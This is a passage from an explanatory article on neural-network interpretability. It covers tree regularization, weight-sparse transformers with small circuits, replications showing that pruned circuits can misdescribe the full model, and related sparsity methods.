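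In the loan example, a tree that reproduces every decision needs three questions on average. A tree that uses only x1 needs one question but is wrong for 12.5% of applicants. If the error is the share of wrong decisions, the two trees have the same total at λ = 0.0625. Above that value, training favors a network that ignores everything except x1.

Training adjusts the weights in small steps, and each step requires information about how a slight change in each weight would affect the penalty. Fitting a tree does not provide this information, so Wu and his co-authors train a second, smaller network to estimate the path length from the weights of the first. They train it on earlier versions of the main network and on random sets of weights, fitting a tree to each to measure the actual path length. Because the main network keeps changing, they have to retrain the estimator on recent examples.

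In a demonstration with two predictors and a curved boundary between the classes, ordinary penalties on weight size did not produce models that were both simple and accurate. The tree penalty produced models that predicted well and had step-shaped boundaries, which a short tree can describe. For tasks that included treating sepsis and HIV, Wu and colleagues report simpler models with no loss of predictive power, while decision trees trained directly on the data were noticeably less accurate.

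A single small tree may not be enough for a complicated task. In *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) train a network to resemble a different small tree in each expert-defined region, such as surgical or non-surgical patients. A surgeon then needs to read only the tree for surgical patients, though auditing the whole network still requires reading every tree.

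Path length also differs from the number of predictors, since the same predictor can appear several times on a path with different thresholds. It measures how much work it takes to follow the tree, so it is only an indirect measure of how well people understand the network. The tree is a surrogate model, so its fidelity to the network still has to be checked.

Pretrained models such as TabPFN have since outperformed networks trained from scratch on one table, but they do not reduce the number of predictors. An analyst could still use LassoNet to select columns and then give only those to a pretrained model.

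### Counting the internal parts of large networks

A list of predictors is of little use when the inputs are pixels or words. Lemhadri and colleagues point out that the same pixel means different things in different images unless the images are aligned. Language models have a similar problem because they take in text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the token in a given position changes with every text. Researchers therefore often count the internal parts of the network involved in a task. They call these parts and the connections between them a circuit.

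In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models to have small circuits. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, normally has almost no weights that are exactly zero, so each neuron is connected to many others. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models.

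They measured circuit size on 20 simple tasks in Python code. In one, the model has to close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark, depending on how it began. For each task, they used a pruning procedure to search for the smallest set of nodes, such as neurons, that still performs well enough when every other node is frozen at its average value. Circuit size is the number of edges, or nonzero weights, between the remaining nodes. It is the same kind of measure as k, the smallest number of predictors that reproduces an output to a chosen tolerance. For these circuits, the tolerance is an average loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 86% for the correct answer.

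The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, then copies the type of mark to the end of the text. When the researchers removed only the nodes in a circuit, performance on the task fell sharply.

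Another circuit determines how many brackets should close a list. It computes how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the preceding text. The researchers therefore predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes, and it did, even in ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting a new failure is good evidence that they understood the mechanism. But they were experts explaining their own models, and they examined only three circuits, chosen for looking simple, and spent about a day on each.

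Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger with the same number of nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better. But Gao and colleagues could not keep circuits interpretable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still describes this as a challenge. Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models ever to match the efficiency of ordinary ones. They also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary model, with connections that translate between the two. Changing the signal for the type of quotation mark in the sparse model then changed the ordinary model's answer,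 but they call these results preliminary.

### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

A replication from February 2026, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. The difference in size was clear in two of three language tasks and weaker in the third. But it also found that a small circuit can perform a task differently from the full model.

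One test used a nonsense task where the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes. Pruning can therefore create behaviour through the choice of which nodes to remove, instead of revealing what the model already does.

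In another test, the model had to choose the pronoun that matched the first of two names in a sentence. The pruning procedure used only sentences with one male and one female name, where a circuit can also succeed by using the second name and choosing the opposite gender. When both names had the same gender, the full model was right for 81% of sentences, but many of the pruned circuits were almost always wrong. These circuits had the right size and a low loss but relied on a shortcut that the full model did not use.

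The result also depends on what replaces the removed parts, as it does when an analyst leaves out predictors. Setting removed nodes to zero usually gave much smaller circuits than setting them to their average values, but the author suspects the larger circuits may have been more faithful. In the post, the author warns against judging circuits by size and task performance alone. The author criticizes the pruning procedure, and sparse training may still be useful with a better one.

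Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examine single weights, so they don't have to choose a task. They set a weight to zero and record where in a large body of text the model's predictions change. A language model then writes a short rule describing those places, for example "numbers between 200 and 210". To test the rule on new text, they restore the weight only where the rule applies. The rule passes if this undoes at least 75% of the damage and restoring the weight everywhere else undoes no more than 25%.

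About 15% of the sampled nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model passed reliably, as did 9.6% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Sparse training therefore makes individual weights much easier to describe, but in sparse models most of their nonzero weights still have no short description that stays accurate on new text.

Other researchers limit how many neurons are active at once instead of how many weights the network has. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small model on children's stories in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer's main processing block can be active for any token. When the model completed "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to" with "eat", 11 neurons were enough to retain 95% of the original probability. For 14 of 15 other sentences, at most 50 neurons were enough.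 The median was 12. An ordinary model with the same prediction error needs only an eighth as many neurons per layer, so the shorter explanations again require a larger network.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether the neurons were easier to describe. A language model wrote a description of what activates each neuron and used it to predict whether the neuron would be active in new examples. Its predictions were right 87% of the time for the sparse model and 61% for the equally accurate ordinary one, compared with 50% for guessing. Earlier work found that such scores agree closely with people's judgements, but this study did not test readers. The circuits also come from setting all other neurons to zero, so they may have the same problem that the February replication found.

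Retraining may not always be necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues found that circuits in ordinary language models are about as small when researchers count neurons as when they count the patterns that a sparse autoencoder extracts (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*). But methods for existing models can produce misleading circuits. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines a tool that replaces parts of a network with a more readable approximation. In a small model whose mechanism was known, the tool matched the model's outputs but represented a calculation with several successive steps as a sum of single steps.
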